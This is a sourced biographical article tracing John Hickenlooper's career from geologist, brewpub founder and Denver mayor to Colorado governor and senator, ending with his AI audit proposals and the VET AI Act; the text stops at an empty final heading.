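# John Hickenlooper: from geologist and Denver mayor to US Senate technology policy

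## Geologist, brewpub founder and mayor of Denver, 1974–2011

John Hickenlooper is a Democratic US senator from Colorado who took office in January 2021. Before that he was a petroleum geologist, a brewpub founder, mayor of Denver and governor of Colorado. He sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles much technology and consumer legislation, so his views on artificial intelligence (AI) could affect what Congress passes. On AI, he is best known for proposing third-party audits, in which an evaluator independent of an AI company checks its systems or safety claims.

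### From English to geology

Hickenlooper grew up outside Philadelphia and earned a bachelor's degree in English at Wesleyan University, in Connecticut, in 1974. He discovered geology only in his last semester. Drawing on his autobiography, *The Opposite of Woe*, Holder (2016) recounts in *Hickenlooper ’74 Releases Engaging Memoir* that he went with a friend to a lecture on leach fields and percolation tests, which concern how waste water drains through soil, and was captivated. He had never taken a geology course, so he stayed at Wesleyan as a special student to complete the prerequisites, then entered the master's program and finished in 1980. He told the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) in its profile *John Hickenlooper* (2003), "Basically I spent five years getting that master's degree. It was brutal."

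His thesis was on welded ash-flow tuff, a rock that forms when hot volcanic ash settles and fuses. He spent his summers during graduate school studying volcanic rocks in Montana, northwest of Yellowstone. He recalled in Elevation Outdoors' *Straight Talk* that a new geologist could then find work only in Houston or Denver, and that he took about five seconds to choose Denver.

Buckhorn Petroleum hired Hickenlooper in Denver in 1981 as an exploration geologist. He had to work out what lay underground from very little data, which he later told AAPG he missed doing. Oil prices then collapsed, and in 1986 Buckhorn was sold and he lost his job. There were no geology jobs in Colorado, and he did not want to leave. Many Buckhorn employees were entitled to one or two years' salary if a sale put them out of work, which may help explain how he could spend the next two years on a business with no income.

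### The Wynkoop Brewing Company

The idea came from a trip to California, where he saw a brewpub, a restaurant that brews its own beer. The Rocky Mountains had no brewpubs, and Colorado law did not yet allow a business to make beer and sell it to customers on the same premises. The law changed in 1988. *One of Colorado’s Most Important Brewpubs Never Even Opened*, an article in the Denver weekly Westword, credits the change to the founders of a rival venture, the Denver Brewing Company.

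Banks were reluctant to lend, and *Brewhaus to statehouse* (Dailing, 2013) counts 33 loan rejections over two years. Dozens of relatives, friends and well-wishers put up money instead, and a loan from Denver's economic development office helped complete the deal, according to Westword's *Through a Glass, Darkly* (1996). During the building work, a sign outside made the city's role public by naming the Revolving Loan Fund, a pool of public money that the city lends out again as borrowers repay. Hickenlooper for Mayor's *About John Hickenlooper* puts the opening budget at $500,000 for 10,000 square feet, but it is a reposted campaign biography and so a weaker source than the others.

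The six original partners were Hickenlooper; Jerry Williams, a geophysicist who had also lost his job; Martha Williams; the chef Mark Schiffler; Barbara McFarlane; and Russell Schehrer, a computer programmer who had won a national home-brewing award in 1985. Wynkoop Brewing Company's *Our Story* credits only the four men. The partners had advertised an opening on August 4, 1988, but did not open until October 18. By then, according to Westword's *How Wynkoop Brewing almost wasn’t the oldest brewpub in Colorado*, they were $40,000 in debt and living on savings. They sold 6,000 cups of beer on opening day at 25 cents each.

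His Senate office still calls the Wynkoop the first brewpub in Colorado, which is nearly right. One in the small town of Paonia had opened earlier but soon failed, and another in Durango opened about two months after the Wynkoop.

The brewpub's effect on its part of Denver is harder to settle. The partners had taken an 1899 warehouse in lower downtown, now called LoDo, which had a rough reputation and many empty storefronts. The National Governors Association's *John Hickenlooper* credits the Wynkoop with helping to spark the district's revival. In *Worth a thousand words*, a 2011 Westword column, Calhoun remembers a neighborhood that was already changing: a historic hotel had reopened after renovation, artists' studios were becoming galleries, and the city was preparing the historic district it created in 1988. The city later built a baseball stadium, Coors Field, two blocks from the brewpub.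 The Wynkoop was the district's first major new venture, a visible bet that other brewpubs soon followed, but the district also had other advantages, including public money.

Hickenlooper also moved into property. His Senate office's *U.S. Senator John Hickenlooper Official Biography* (2022) credits him and his partners with renovating nearly a full block of LoDo warehouses, including 90 units of affordable housing, and his company with leading work on more than a dozen historic buildings in Midwestern cities. The biography leaves out the failures, but *Hickenlooper brews more than beer* reports that the Wynkoop partners backed out of three of the 12 brewpubs and restaurants they had launched or bought. No bank would lend for the floors above the brewpub, so he sold all 15 lofts there at cost. Another LoDo project lost its planned experimental school and cheap parking structure. In 2003 he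 still had seven restaurants and bars in Denver.

### The 2003 election

Hickenlooper first became a public figure in a dispute over the name of a football stadium. In 2001 the naming rights for the replacement for Mile High Stadium, home of the Denver Broncos, were up for sale, and the mayor asked him to help fight the plan. The fight ended in a compromise, with the new stadium named Invesco Field at Mile High, though Holder calls it a success.

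He then ran for mayor "essentially as a lark," according to Penguin Random House's description of his memoir, *The Opposite of Woe*. He had never run for anything, even at school, and civic leaders had suggested the idea. But he told AAPG in the year he won that he had spent his free time for two years visiting 15 other cities and asking their mayors whether one person could make a difference in the job, which is hard to reconcile with the publisher's description.

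The campaign presented him as a businessman from outside politics. In one television ad he tried on a cowboy hat and western shirt because people wanted him to look "more mayoral," told viewers he was no professional politician, walked past a black Mercedes and rode off on a moped. In another he fed coins into parking meters, a joke about a recent rise in parking rates. Denver was in a downturn, and the humorous ads also conveyed his promise to run the city for less money.

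On May 6, 2003, Hickenlooper led a field of seven with 49,185 votes, or 43.3 percent. Don Mares, the city auditor, came second with 25,308, or 22.3 percent. Since nobody had passed 50 percent, the two went to a runoff. Both were Democrats, though the race was officially nonpartisan, and their support split largely between business and labor. *Hickenlooper wins mayoral runoff* (2003) reported that construction and property figures backed Hickenlooper, while unions and city workers backed Mares.

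Mares criticized Hickenlooper for becoming a millionaire with the help of low-interest city loans. Hickenlooper replied that Mares did not understand how economic development works, according to *Businessman and loft developer makes mayoral run off* (2003). A city loan had helped open the Wynkoop, so Hickenlooper was not purely self-made, but cities make such loans so that someone will open a business in a neglected warehouse. On June 3 Hickenlooper won by 69,526 votes to 38,126, or 64.6 percent to 35.4, and became the first business owner elected mayor of Denver in 30 years.

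### Governing Denver

Hickenlooper took office in July 2003 under a city charter that gives the mayor much more power than the council. A few months later he told AAPG that he was running the city partly on habits from geology. One was patience, and he weighed some city investments over 50 to 100 years. Another was the method of multiple working hypotheses, in which scientists keep several rival explanations until the evidence rules some out. For problems at city hall he used a looser version: "you devise several experiments to find several possible best ways to solve it." He told his staff to work that way too.

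As the new mayor, Hickenlooper inherited a budget shortfall of about $70 million, which *Time* magazine called the worst in the city's history. In 2005, *Time* named him one of the country's five best big-city mayors and credited him with closing the gap in his first term "without major service cuts or layoffs," though there may have been smaller ones. Holder gives some of the credit to Michael Bennet, who left a lucrative private-sector job to become Hickenlooper's chief of staff and knew how to negotiate complex financial deals. Bennet later ran Denver's schools and became a US senator before Hickenlooper did.

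**FasTracks** was a plan to build new rail and express bus lines across the Denver region, and it needed a tax increase that voters in eight counties would accept. The mayor of Denver could not win that vote alone, because suburban voters had to believe they would get something for their money. Hickenlooper's Senate office says he unified all 34 mayors in the metropolitan area behind the plan. In November 2004, voters approved an extra sales tax of 0.4 percent. The plan was then expected to cost $4.7 billion and be completed in 2017.

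The plan succeeded in building a coalition, but its forecasts were badly wrong. By 2010 the expected cost had climbed to $6.5 billion, while projected revenue had fallen to $4.1 billion. Much of the system has been built. Trains reached Golden in 2013, Denver's airport in 2016, Aurora in 2017, Wheat Ridge in 2019 and Thornton in 2020. But the line planned to run 41 miles northwest through Boulder to Longmont stops at Westminster, a near suburb, although people in the northwest have been paying the tax since 2005. In February 2026 Patrick O'Keefe, who chairs the board of the Regional Transportation District, said that the plan would never be finished. The district, not the city, drew up the estimates and ran construction, so Hickenlooper is not mainly responsible for the overruns. Still, the broken promise to the northwest counts against the bargain he helped to sell.

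**The homelessness plan.** In January 2003 a federal council challenged mayors to end homelessness in their cities within ten years. According to the Denver Office of the Auditor's *Denver's Road Home* (2015), Hickenlooper responded by forming a planning group, which reported in September 2003, and in October he appointed 41 people to a commission to write and carry out a plan. The plan, published in 2005, had eight goals, ranging from shelter beds to zoning reform. Its targets included 3,193 units of permanent and transitional housing and 580 job opportunities a year. In April 2007 he signed an executive order directing the city's human services department to coordinate the work through an office known as Denver's Road Home. The city's budget for it rose from $568,000 in 2003 to $4.8 million in 2007.

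Homelessness did not end, and in April 2015, a few months before the plan expired, the elected city auditor, Dennis Gallagher, published a severe review. The auditors mainly complained that nobody could tell whether the program had worked. The plan had called for new data and analysis every year. Service providers sent in quarterly reports, but staff read them one at a time and kept no central record, and the office began to set up methods for analyzing them only in the last six months of the ten years. A consultant hired in 2012 to evaluate the program could not do so because the office had never agreed on how to measure success. Gallagher said that for all the spending, "we don't know if anything is actually getting any better," as Colorado Public Radio's *Denver auditor slams city's $63M plan to end homelessness* (2015) reported.

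The $63 million in that headline roughly equals the city's budgets for 2005 to 2014 plus the $17.5 million that donors gave. *Our Town*, in the Denver city magazine *5280*, gives a higher figure of $72.3 million in public and private money.

Hickenlooper, by then governor, responded in an interview quoted in Colorado Public Radio's *What's next after Denver's 10 year push end homelessness*. He said that no one was more disappointed than he was, but that 280 American cities had made such plans and their mayors had always known the plans would not end homelessness. He called the ten-year goal "a marketing effort to get everyone's attention." Bennie Milliner, who ran Denver's Road Home, rejected the audit outright, saying that the city knew where the money had gone and what it had done, and that the program was still housing 300 to 400 people a month.

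Hickenlooper's answer addresses the missed deadline but not the auditors' complaint, which would stand even if the goal had been modest. The plan set a measurable target of 3,193 homes, so it was not all marketing. The city did fairly well on that target. After seven years the office reported 2,653 homes added, about 83 percent of the total. But the city could not show whether fewer people were homeless as a result. Its annual count was a poor guide, and the drop in 2014 came partly from about a thousand homeless people declining to fill in the survey.

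Hickenlooper left city hall in January 2011, a little past the halfway point, so his successor's administration was responsible for the later failures to act on advice. But the consultant also found that the program had not been measuring its progress from year to year, and that seems to go back to Hickenlooper's time as mayor.

Denver voters re-elected him on May 1, 2007, before most of this was known. He received 68,568 votes to 10,053 for Danny Lopez, his only opponent on the ballot. Accounts of his career usually give his share as 88 percent, but his share of the official count, including write-in votes, was 86.3 percent. He resigned in January 2011 to become governor.

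## Governor of Colorado, presidential candidate and Senate candidate, 2011–2020

Hickenlooper won the governorship in November 2010 with 51 percent of the vote, after the Democratic incumbent, Bill Ritter, chose not to run again. Two opponents split the conservative vote. Tom Tancredo, a former Republican congressman running for the American Constitution Party, took 36.4 percent, and Dan Maes, the Republican nominee, took 11.1. The split alone does not explain the result, since Hickenlooper won a majority. In 2014 he beat the Republican Bob Beauprez much more narrowly, by 49.3 percent to 46, or about 68,000 votes out of two million.

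He called himself a fiscal conservative and said that Americans wanted "better government, not bigger government," but he enlarged the state's role in health care. He used the federal Affordable Care Act to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and to set up a state insurance marketplace. The share of Coloradans without insurance fell from 14.3 percent in 2013 to 6.5 percent in 2017, though premiums kept rising.

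### Methane rules for oil and gas

Fracking, which frees oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, had helped set off a drilling boom, and several Colorado towns had banned it. Hickenlooper, a former petroleum geologist, mostly sided with the industry. He told a US Senate committee in 2013 that he had drunk a glass of fracking fluid made by the oil services company Halliburton, and he argued that the state, not towns, had the power to regulate drilling. But ozone, a main ingredient of smog, already exceeded federal limits near Denver, and oil and gas operations made it worse. That pollution prompted him to ask energy companies and environmentalists to write new rules together, according to *New Colorado Methane Emissions Rules* (2014).

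In November 2013, the state proposed rules to limit methane from oil and gas operations. The proposal was a deal with three producers, Anadarko, Noble Energy and Encana, and the Environmental Defense Fund, according to Reuters' *Colorado Creates Rules to Reduce Fracking Emissions*. After four days of hearings, the state's Air Quality Control Commission adopted the rules largely unchanged on February 23, 2014. Colorado became the first state with such limits, according to Scientific American's *Colorado First State to Limit Methane Pollution from Oil and Gas Wells*. Methane, the main component of natural gas, has about 30 times the warming power of carbon dioxide.

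Companies had to install equipment that captured 95 percent of both methane and volatile organic compounds, gases that help form ozone. They also had to inspect their largest sites for leaks every month and their smallest once a year, and fix leaks within five working days unless they could show they needed longer. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) found that thousands of sites in Texas had no repair deadline. Colorado's regulators predicted that the rules would keep at least 92,000 tons of volatile organic compounds out of the air each year, more than all the state's cars emitted.

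The producers had their own reasons to agree, including that they could sell the gas they captured. In a broadcast carried by KCUR (2014), Ted Brown of Noble Energy spoke of "a social license to operate," and Dan Grossman of the Environmental Defense Fund said that public resistance had helped bring companies into negotiations. The local bans that Hickenlooper opposed probably strengthened his bargaining position.

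Only DCP Midstream and the three companies that had negotiated the proposal fully supported the rules. Two trade groups, the Colorado Oil & Gas Association and the Colorado Petroleum Association, argued against the methane controls. They also wanted to exempt companies from frequent inspections if their previous inspection had found few leaks. Sandra Steingraber, an environmental health scientist who founded New Yorkers Against Fracking, told the Center for Public Integrity that no amount of regulation could deal with the health problems of gas drilling. "What we need is no fracking," she said. The rules did not try to reduce drilling.

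### Marijuana and guns

In November 2012 Colorado voters passed Amendment 64, making Colorado and Washington the first states to legalize the sale and recreational use of marijuana. Hickenlooper had opposed the measure, as he had a more limited one in Denver in 2005. He said Amendment 64 "sends the wrong message to kids that drugs are OK" and warned that federal authorities would not ignore states that tried to override federal law. After the vote he worked with the legislature to put the amendment into effect, and federal authorities did not crack down on sales.

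His opinion of legalization changed as the results came in. In 2016 he said it was "beginning to look like it might work," and in 2019 he said that what he had feared had "not come to pass." In his budget request for 2017–18, he asked lawmakers for $12.3 million in marijuana taxes to build homes for chronically homeless people.

Gun control did his party more political damage. On March 20, 2013, eight months after the mass shooting at a movie theater in the Denver suburb of Aurora, Hickenlooper signed bills that required background checks on all gun transfers except gifts within immediate families and banned magazines of more than 15 rounds. *Denver Post* polling found that most Coloradans supported the measures. Opponents still gathered enough signatures to force recall elections, and voters removed two Democratic state senators, John Morse and Angela Giron. A third, Evie Hudak, resigned.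 In 2018 Hickenlooper backed a "red flag" bill to let judges temporarily restrict gun access for people who posed a significant danger, but it never got out of committee in the Republican-controlled state Senate.

### Ride-sharing and self-driving cars

Hickenlooper preferred light rules for new technology businesses. In 2014 he signed the Transportation Network Company Act, which, according to Time, made Colorado the first state to authorize services such as Uber and Lyft through its legislature. California had regulated them a year earlier through its utilities commission. The Colorado law required background checks on drivers but held them only to the minimum insurance standards for non-commercial drivers. Hickenlooper acknowledged that these standards might be too weak and asked state agencies to monitor progress and report back. He also asked the state's utilities commission to reconsider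 the burden it placed on taxis and limousines.

Colorado's self-driving vehicle law, *Senate Bill 17-213* (Colorado General Assembly, 2017), covers systems that can do all the driving without human supervision. Anyone may use such a system if it can comply with every state and federal law that applies to what it is doing. If it cannot, the developer needs approval from the Colorado State Patrol and the state transportation department before testing it, and police may impound a vehicle that lacks that approval. No state agency or city may set different standards for automated systems than for human drivers. The transportation department must report on testing to a legislative committee every year. Existing law governs liability for a crash.

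The law does not say who should check that a car's system can obey the law before the car goes on the road. In practice, that leaves the first judgment to the developer. One lawmaker explained in Colorado Public Radio's *Lawmakers Put ‘Light Touch’ On Regulations As They Anticipate Colorado’s Driverless Car* that legislators could not answer basic questions, such as how the cars would cope with snow, and did not want to regulate them out of existence before anyone could answer them. The state Senate passed the bill 22 to 13, with most of the opposition from Hickenlooper's fellow Democrats. When he signed it on June 1, 2017, he called it "the right balance that allows Colorado to be a hotbed of innovation," as quoted in Cournoyer's *Driverless Car Testing Gets the Right of Way in Colorado*.

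### Cybersecurity and job training

The National Cybersecurity Center in Colorado Springs grew out of a trade mission to Israel, where Hickenlooper met officials of the country's National Cyber Bureau and came home wanting something similar, Government Technology reported. In January 2016 he described a center with about 100 staff who would help businesses, nonprofits and government agencies fend off and recover from cyberattacks, train public officials and do research. The plan had support from both parties. The bill passed the state House 52 to 13 and the Senate 30 to 5, according to the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, where Hickenlooper signed it that May.

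When the National Cybersecurity Center opened in its permanent home in January 2018, it had four employees, 4 percent of the planned staff, and no plans to help anyone recover from an attack. An interim chief executive was turning it into a self-funding think tank. The state had provided $7.93 million, but nearly all of it went to repairing the roof and replacing the electrical, heating and cooling systems of a former satellite plant, according to Government Technology's *National Cybersecurity Center Opens in Colorado*. Hickenlooper said that things started from scratch never turn out as planned, and that the center would do more for national security than he had first thought.

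He signed other laws on data and security. The Student Data Transparency and Security Act of 2016 put new duties on those who handle students' personal information, and a legal note on JD Supra reported that some considered it one of the country's toughest student privacy laws. In May 2018 he signed a bill on protecting state records, Colorado General Assembly's *SB18-086* (2018). Among other things, it provided that UCCS and its nonprofit partners "may consider" encouraging work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidelines, but it did not require them to do so.

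Private money largely funded his job-training programs. In March 2016 Hickenlooper launched Skillful, an online and in-person service based on people's skills and not just their degrees, with its backer, the Markle Foundation, and a co-founder of LinkedIn (Markle Foundation, *Skillful Goes Live in Colorado*, 2016). The following year Microsoft committed more than $25 million over three years to expand the program across Colorado and then to other states (Microsoft, 2017). In February 2018 twenty governors formed a network to spread the approach.

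CareerWise Colorado, announced in September 2016, gives high school students paid apprenticeships. Hickenlooper was among the officials and business leaders who had visited Switzerland to study its apprenticeships, according to Chalkbeat's *With powerful backers, new Colorado apprenticeship program seeks to build ‘middle class of tomorrow’* (2016). Bloomberg Philanthropies and JPMorgan Chase provided $9.5 million and the state contributed nothing, according to Colorado Public Radio (2016). Hickenlooper told PBS that a fast-growing economy needed talent, much of it with "middle skills" rather than PhDs. The pilot aimed to train 1,000 students and place them with 500 employers by 2020, according to MDRC's *CareerWise Colorado Study*.

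### The presidential campaign

Hickenlooper entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination on March 4, 2019, two months after leaving the governor's office. He ran as a centrist who believed in markets but wanted firmer rules for them. He worried about monopolies in the technology industry, naming Amazon, and proposed using the Clayton Antitrust Act of 1914 against anticompetitive behavior. He was less cautious on some social questions. He was willing to decriminalize marijuana nationally, wanted to let states allow supervised drug injection sites, and favored legal, regulated sex work. He called the Trump administration's separation of migrant families "kidnapping."

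On June 13 he spoke at the National Press Club in Washington in defense of "regulated capitalism," in the words of a caption in CBS News' *John Hickenlooper Fined $2,700+ In Connection With Two Ethics Violations*. Part of his argument was that Democrats would help Donald Trump win a second term unless they said clearly that they were not socialists.

The campaign never gained much support in a crowded field, probably in part because moderate Democrats already had a much better-known candidate in former vice president Joe Biden. Hickenlooper also had an attractive alternative in Colorado's Senate race. Although he was not yet running, a mid-July primary poll gave him 44 percent and no rival more than 12. He withdrew from the presidential race on August 15 and announced for the Senate a week later.

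### The gift-ban ruling and the 2020 Senate election

The national Democratic committee for Senate races quickly endorsed him, which annoyed candidates who were already running. By June 2020 his only remaining opponent in the primary was Andrew Romanoff, a former speaker of the Colorado House. Less than four weeks before the vote, a state ethics commission ruled that Hickenlooper had broken the law as governor.

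Colorado's constitution bars public officials from accepting gifts above a set value, which was $59 in 2018. The Public Trust Institute, which former Republican speaker Frank McNulty had formed two days earlier, filed a complaint against Hickenlooper. The Colorado Independent Ethics Commission held a hearing on six trips and found violations on two, according to its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*. In March 2018 Hickenlooper flew to Connecticut for the commissioning of the submarine USS *Colorado* on a private plane provided by the developer MDC Holdings, and attended a small private dinner at the company's expense. That June he accepted meals and ground transportation from the carmaker Fiat Chrysler at the Bilderberg Meetings, an invitation-only conference in Turin, Italy.

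The submarine ceremony was official business, but the commission held that the state should have paid for his travel. Hickenlooper argued that he had thought his Turin hotel bill of about $1,500 covered everything. The commission did not accept this, because his credit card statement showed only a hotel charge.

The commission cleared him on the other four trips. On two, he flew home on friends' planes, once after his wife's medical procedure and once after officiating at the wedding of Kimbal Musk, Elon Musk's brother. On the other two, he used his chief of staff's plane, and the two men worked on state business during the flights. Elizabeth Espinosa Krupa, the chair, dissented on the Connecticut trip, which she thought was a legitimate gift to the state. Another commissioner, Yeulin Willett, would have found a violation over the Musk flight too.

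The penalty was double the value of the gifts. Because nobody had proved what they cost, the commission estimated the one-way flight at $1,100 and a day's luxury car rental at $275, which produced fines of $2,200 and $550. It had too little evidence to estimate the value of the meals. The $2,750 total was still the largest fine in the commission's 13-year history, according to Colorado Politics (2020).

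Hickenlooper made things worse by ignoring a subpoena for the first day of the hearing, which the commission held remotely because of the coronavirus pandemic. He said a remote hearing denied him due process. The commission found him in contempt but imposed no extra fine for it, and he testified the next day, after a court had ordered him to appear. His campaign said he accepted the findings and took responsibility, and he did not appeal. But he refused to apologize in two debates with Romanoff, according to the Associated Press' *Ethics panel fines former Colorado Gov. Hickenlooper $2,750*, and he had long called the complaint politically motivated. That is easy to believe given the complaint's origins, but they have no bearing on whether he took the flight. He also admitted that he had no formal training in the state's ethics law and had several times not asked the commission for advice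 about a gift.

Romanoff and national Republicans attacked him over the ruling, but he still won the nomination on June 30, beating Romanoff by 58.7 percent to 41.3. In November he faced Cory Gardner, a first-term Republican whom many forecasters considered the most vulnerable senator in his party. Hickenlooper won by 1,731,114 votes to 1,429,492, or 53.5 percent to 44.2. Colorado's shift toward the Democrats explains much of the roughly nine-point margin, since Trump lost the state that day by about four points more than Gardner did.

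## Chairing the consumer protection subcommittee and proposing AI audits, 2021–2024

By 2023, two years into his first term, Hickenlooper chaired two Senate subcommittees that dealt with AI. One, under the Commerce Committee, covered consumer protection, product safety and data security. The other, under the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, covered employment and workplace safety.

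These posts let Hickenlooper hold hearings, question witnesses and press companies and agencies for answers, but he could not pass legislation on his own. A technology bill needed the approval of the full Commerce Committee, chaired by Maria Cantwell of Washington, and then a vote in the Senate. Hickenlooper was twelfth in seniority among the committee's 14 majority senators.

He began in April 2023, when he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wrote to technology companies to ask how they were using the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms an AI system might cause. He later said the replies showed that the framework was helping companies make their products fairer and more accountable, though his only evidence was the companies' own accounts. In September he wrote to the acting national cyber director about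 AI's threat to the country's cyber infrastructure, according to his office. A week later he and the Republican John Thune urged the White House science office to develop federal standards for identifying AI-generated content.

### Two hearings in 2023

The consumer protection subcommittee met on September 12, 2023, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the full record. Two of the four witnesses spoke for the technology industry: Victoria Espinel of BSA, which represents business software companies, and Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council. The other two were Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sam Gregory, who ran WITNESS, a group that helps journalists identify deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

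Hickenlooper asked what rights people have when AI companies train on their work. Krishnan replied that creators were getting no notice. One remedy was software that changes an image in ways people cannot see but that stop an AI model from learning from it, so that a developer who wanted the original would have to license it. Hickenlooper also asked what companies should tell consumers. Krishnan thought they should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and get permission before training on the conversation.

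Gregory had helped examine the risks of a technical standard for recording where a photo or video came from. Hickenlooper asked how such records could avoid exposing the people who made the content. Gregory said they should show how something was made but not who made it, because authoritarian governments could use names to track people.

Espinel told him that BSA's members already assessed the effects of their AI systems, but that NIST's framework was not enough. BSA wanted Congress to require these assessments for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, but to let companies do them internally. In a written answer to Ted Cruz of Texas, the full committee's senior Republican, Espinel explained that internal teams could consider information that would be hard to share with outsiders without raising trade secret and privacy concerns. The bill Hickenlooper introduced the next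 year would instead encourage outside checks without requiring them.

His written questions after the hearing show he was already thinking about reviewers' independence. He pointed out that companies' internal AI review boards consisted mostly of their own staff, and asked what happened when the board and the engineers disagreed. Espinel said such a board can typically identify changes for engineers to make, and Strayer said practices varied by company, but neither explained how disputes were settled.

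Hickenlooper also asked Krishnan about the limits of red-teaming, in which experts look for flaws by trying to make a system misbehave. Krishnan replied that the term was not well defined for AI and that recent efforts were too narrow, concentrating on prompts that produced bad answers. He wanted broader testing before release and a national center to collect and investigate AI failures after release, like the existing emergency response teams for computer security.

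Cruz opposed new rules. In a statement for the record, he argued that existing laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, already covered many uses of AI, and that Congress understood the technology so poorly that it would do more harm than good by regulating it. "Let's pause before we regulate," he wrote. Other Republicans were less hostile. Blackburn and Jerry Moran of Kansas complained that Congress had still not passed a data privacy law.

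In October 2023 Hickenlooper's employment subcommittee held a hearing on how employers and workers were preparing for AI. He and Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, followed up the next winter by asking the acting labor secretary, Julie Su, how her department was carrying out the tasks that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI had given it. One was to study how well federal agencies could help workers whose jobs AI disrupted. The senators also asked how the department would improve training and whether any existing law needed updating.

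### The "trust, but verify" speech

On February 5, 2024, Hickenlooper set out his own proposals for AI auditing standards, consumer data protection and transparency at the Silicon Flatirons conference, hosted by the University of Colorado's law school in Boulder. The Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024) contains the text.

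He argued mainly from the example of social media companies, which he said Congress had largely let regulate themselves. He blamed this self-regulation for terrorist recruitment through YouTube recommendations, suicides among young people and the sexual exploitation of children, and asked whether the country wanted to "recreate the social media self-policing tragedy with AI." He had recently written to the heads of X and Meta about sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift, which stayed online for 17 hours, according to press coverage in the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *ICYMI* (2024). He also questioned whether the law should shield AI companies from liability if they did too little to prevent harm.

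The first of the framework's three priorities for regulation was transparency and literacy. Hickenlooper wanted clear labels on AI-generated images and wanted people to know when an AI system was making a hiring decision about them. He also wanted companies to disclose what data they had trained their models on. He conceded that disclosure alone "isn't a silver bullet," and said that consumers and workers, including blue-collar workers without the time or money to teach themselves, also had to learn how to use AI. He said small businesses needed help too, so that they could compete with larger ones.

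In the speech, Hickenlooper treated workforce training as part of literacy, though Politico's summary listed it separately. Citing a Stanford study, he also said that generative AI could raise workers' productivity by more than 35 percent within five to ten years, and asked whether owners and investors would keep all the gains. He wanted workers to share them but did not propose how.

His second priority was data privacy. He called for a national law that would limit how much unnecessary personal data companies collect and sell. It would require people's real consent to the use of their data, rather than a click through a pop-up window. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce the law.

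The third was an international coalition, in which he wanted the United States to lead in writing common rules and technical standards. This was partly so that American companies would face one set of rules abroad, and partly because scammers look for the product with the weakest safeguards, wherever it comes from. He asked Congress to give NIST enough money for this work.

Hickenlooper's proposal for third-party AI audits drew the most attention, though it was not one of the three priorities. He presented audits as a way to check compliance with whatever rules Congress eventually made. "We cannot rely on self-reporting alone," he said, arguing that qualified outsiders should verify companies' claims that they comply with federal law. He pointed out that audits of finances, computer systems and performance had existed for years, and that the government does not take people's word that they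 have paid their taxes. The first step would be to set criteria for AI auditors and a path to certification. Without a common baseline, he warned, companies would hire the cheapest auditor.

The comparison with financial audits leaves out two things that make those audits work. Accountants check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, and the law requires companies that sell shares to the public to be audited. AI had no equivalent rules. Hickenlooper spoke of "the absence of U.S. laws for AI," so in early 2024 an auditor could have checked compliance only with general laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights.

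He ended by warning that today's generative AI might one day become artificial general intelligence, and that the prospect of an unregulated industry developing it "should scare us all into action."

At a Punchbowl News event on June 12, 2024, the journalist Jake Sherman asked Hickenlooper what kind of third party could oversee AI. "Well, I mean, it's got to be somebody," he answered, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Hickenlooper on AI Auditing Standards* (2024). He compared self-regulation to letting high school students grade their own papers, but that did not answer Sherman's question. His bill the following month left much of the answer to NIST and an advisory committee.

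### How the VET AI Act would work

Hickenlooper introduced the *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* on July 24, 2024, with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. The bill uses the word "assurance" for what he had called auditing, and it covers two kinds of assurance.

In **external assurance**, an outsider evaluates an AI system. The evaluator may check a company's claims about how the system works and how the company tested it, or look for serious errors, vulnerabilities or harm to society. The evaluator cannot share owners or employees with the company, must be able to show financial independence from it, and needs expertise in data privacy, security and AI risk management. The bill does not define financial independence or say who would pay. These omissions could matter a good deal, because an auditing firm that earns most of its income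 from one AI developer has a reason to keep that developer happy.

In **internal assurance**, a company evaluates its own system, using a reporting structure that encourages impartial findings and prevents conflicts of interest.

The process would begin at NIST, which would have one year after the bill became law to write guidelines for both kinds of assurance. It would work with the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and private organizations, and would have to take public comments on at least one draft for 30 days or more. The guidelines would cover:

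- consumer privacy, harm to individuals, the quality of datasets, and how a company documents and governs its systems
- common definitions for methods of testing and evaluation
- when, how often and how thoroughly to evaluate a system, depending on its risks
- the qualifications and expertise an evaluator should have
- the minimum information and technical resources an evaluator should get
- how to report results, fix problems and protect confidential information.

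Within 90 days of publication, the secretary of commerce would appoint an advisory committee to look further into evaluators' qualifications. Its members would include AI developers, organizations that assess AI, consumer advocates, civil rights groups and labor unions. They would study how other fields license or accredit the people who check compliance, and have a year to recommend what AI evaluators should know, how independent they should be, and whether existing programs could accredit them.

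The secretary would also begin studying the assurance industry within the same 90 days. The study would cover whether evaluators had enough staff, tools and computing power, how well they protected companies' secrets, and the demand for their services. It would also cover whether laboratories that NIST already accredits for other testing could evaluate AI.

When he announced the bill, Hickenlooper said that AI was moving faster than anyone had expected and that Congress had to "move just as fast." If the bill had become law at the end of 2024 and everyone had used the full time allowed, the advisory committee's recommendations would have arrived in about March 2027.

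Developers could ignore the guidelines, refuse an outside evaluation or withhold a bad result without penalty under the bill. The bill also does not create the certification that Hickenlooper had called for in Boulder, since NIST and the advisory committee could only make recommendations. It sets no guardrails, although a press release from Hickenlooper's office said that evaluators would verify compliance with "established guardrails."

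The voluntary approach helps explain the unusual range of groups that endorsed the bill in that release. They included two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association, as well as the Center for AI Policy, which wanted Congress to require outside audits. Capito described the guidelines as voluntary and purely helpful to developers that adopted them. Some supporters also had a professional interest, including the Institute of Internal Auditors, which thanked Hickenlooper's staff for the chance to supply some of the bill's wording.

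### The missing methods

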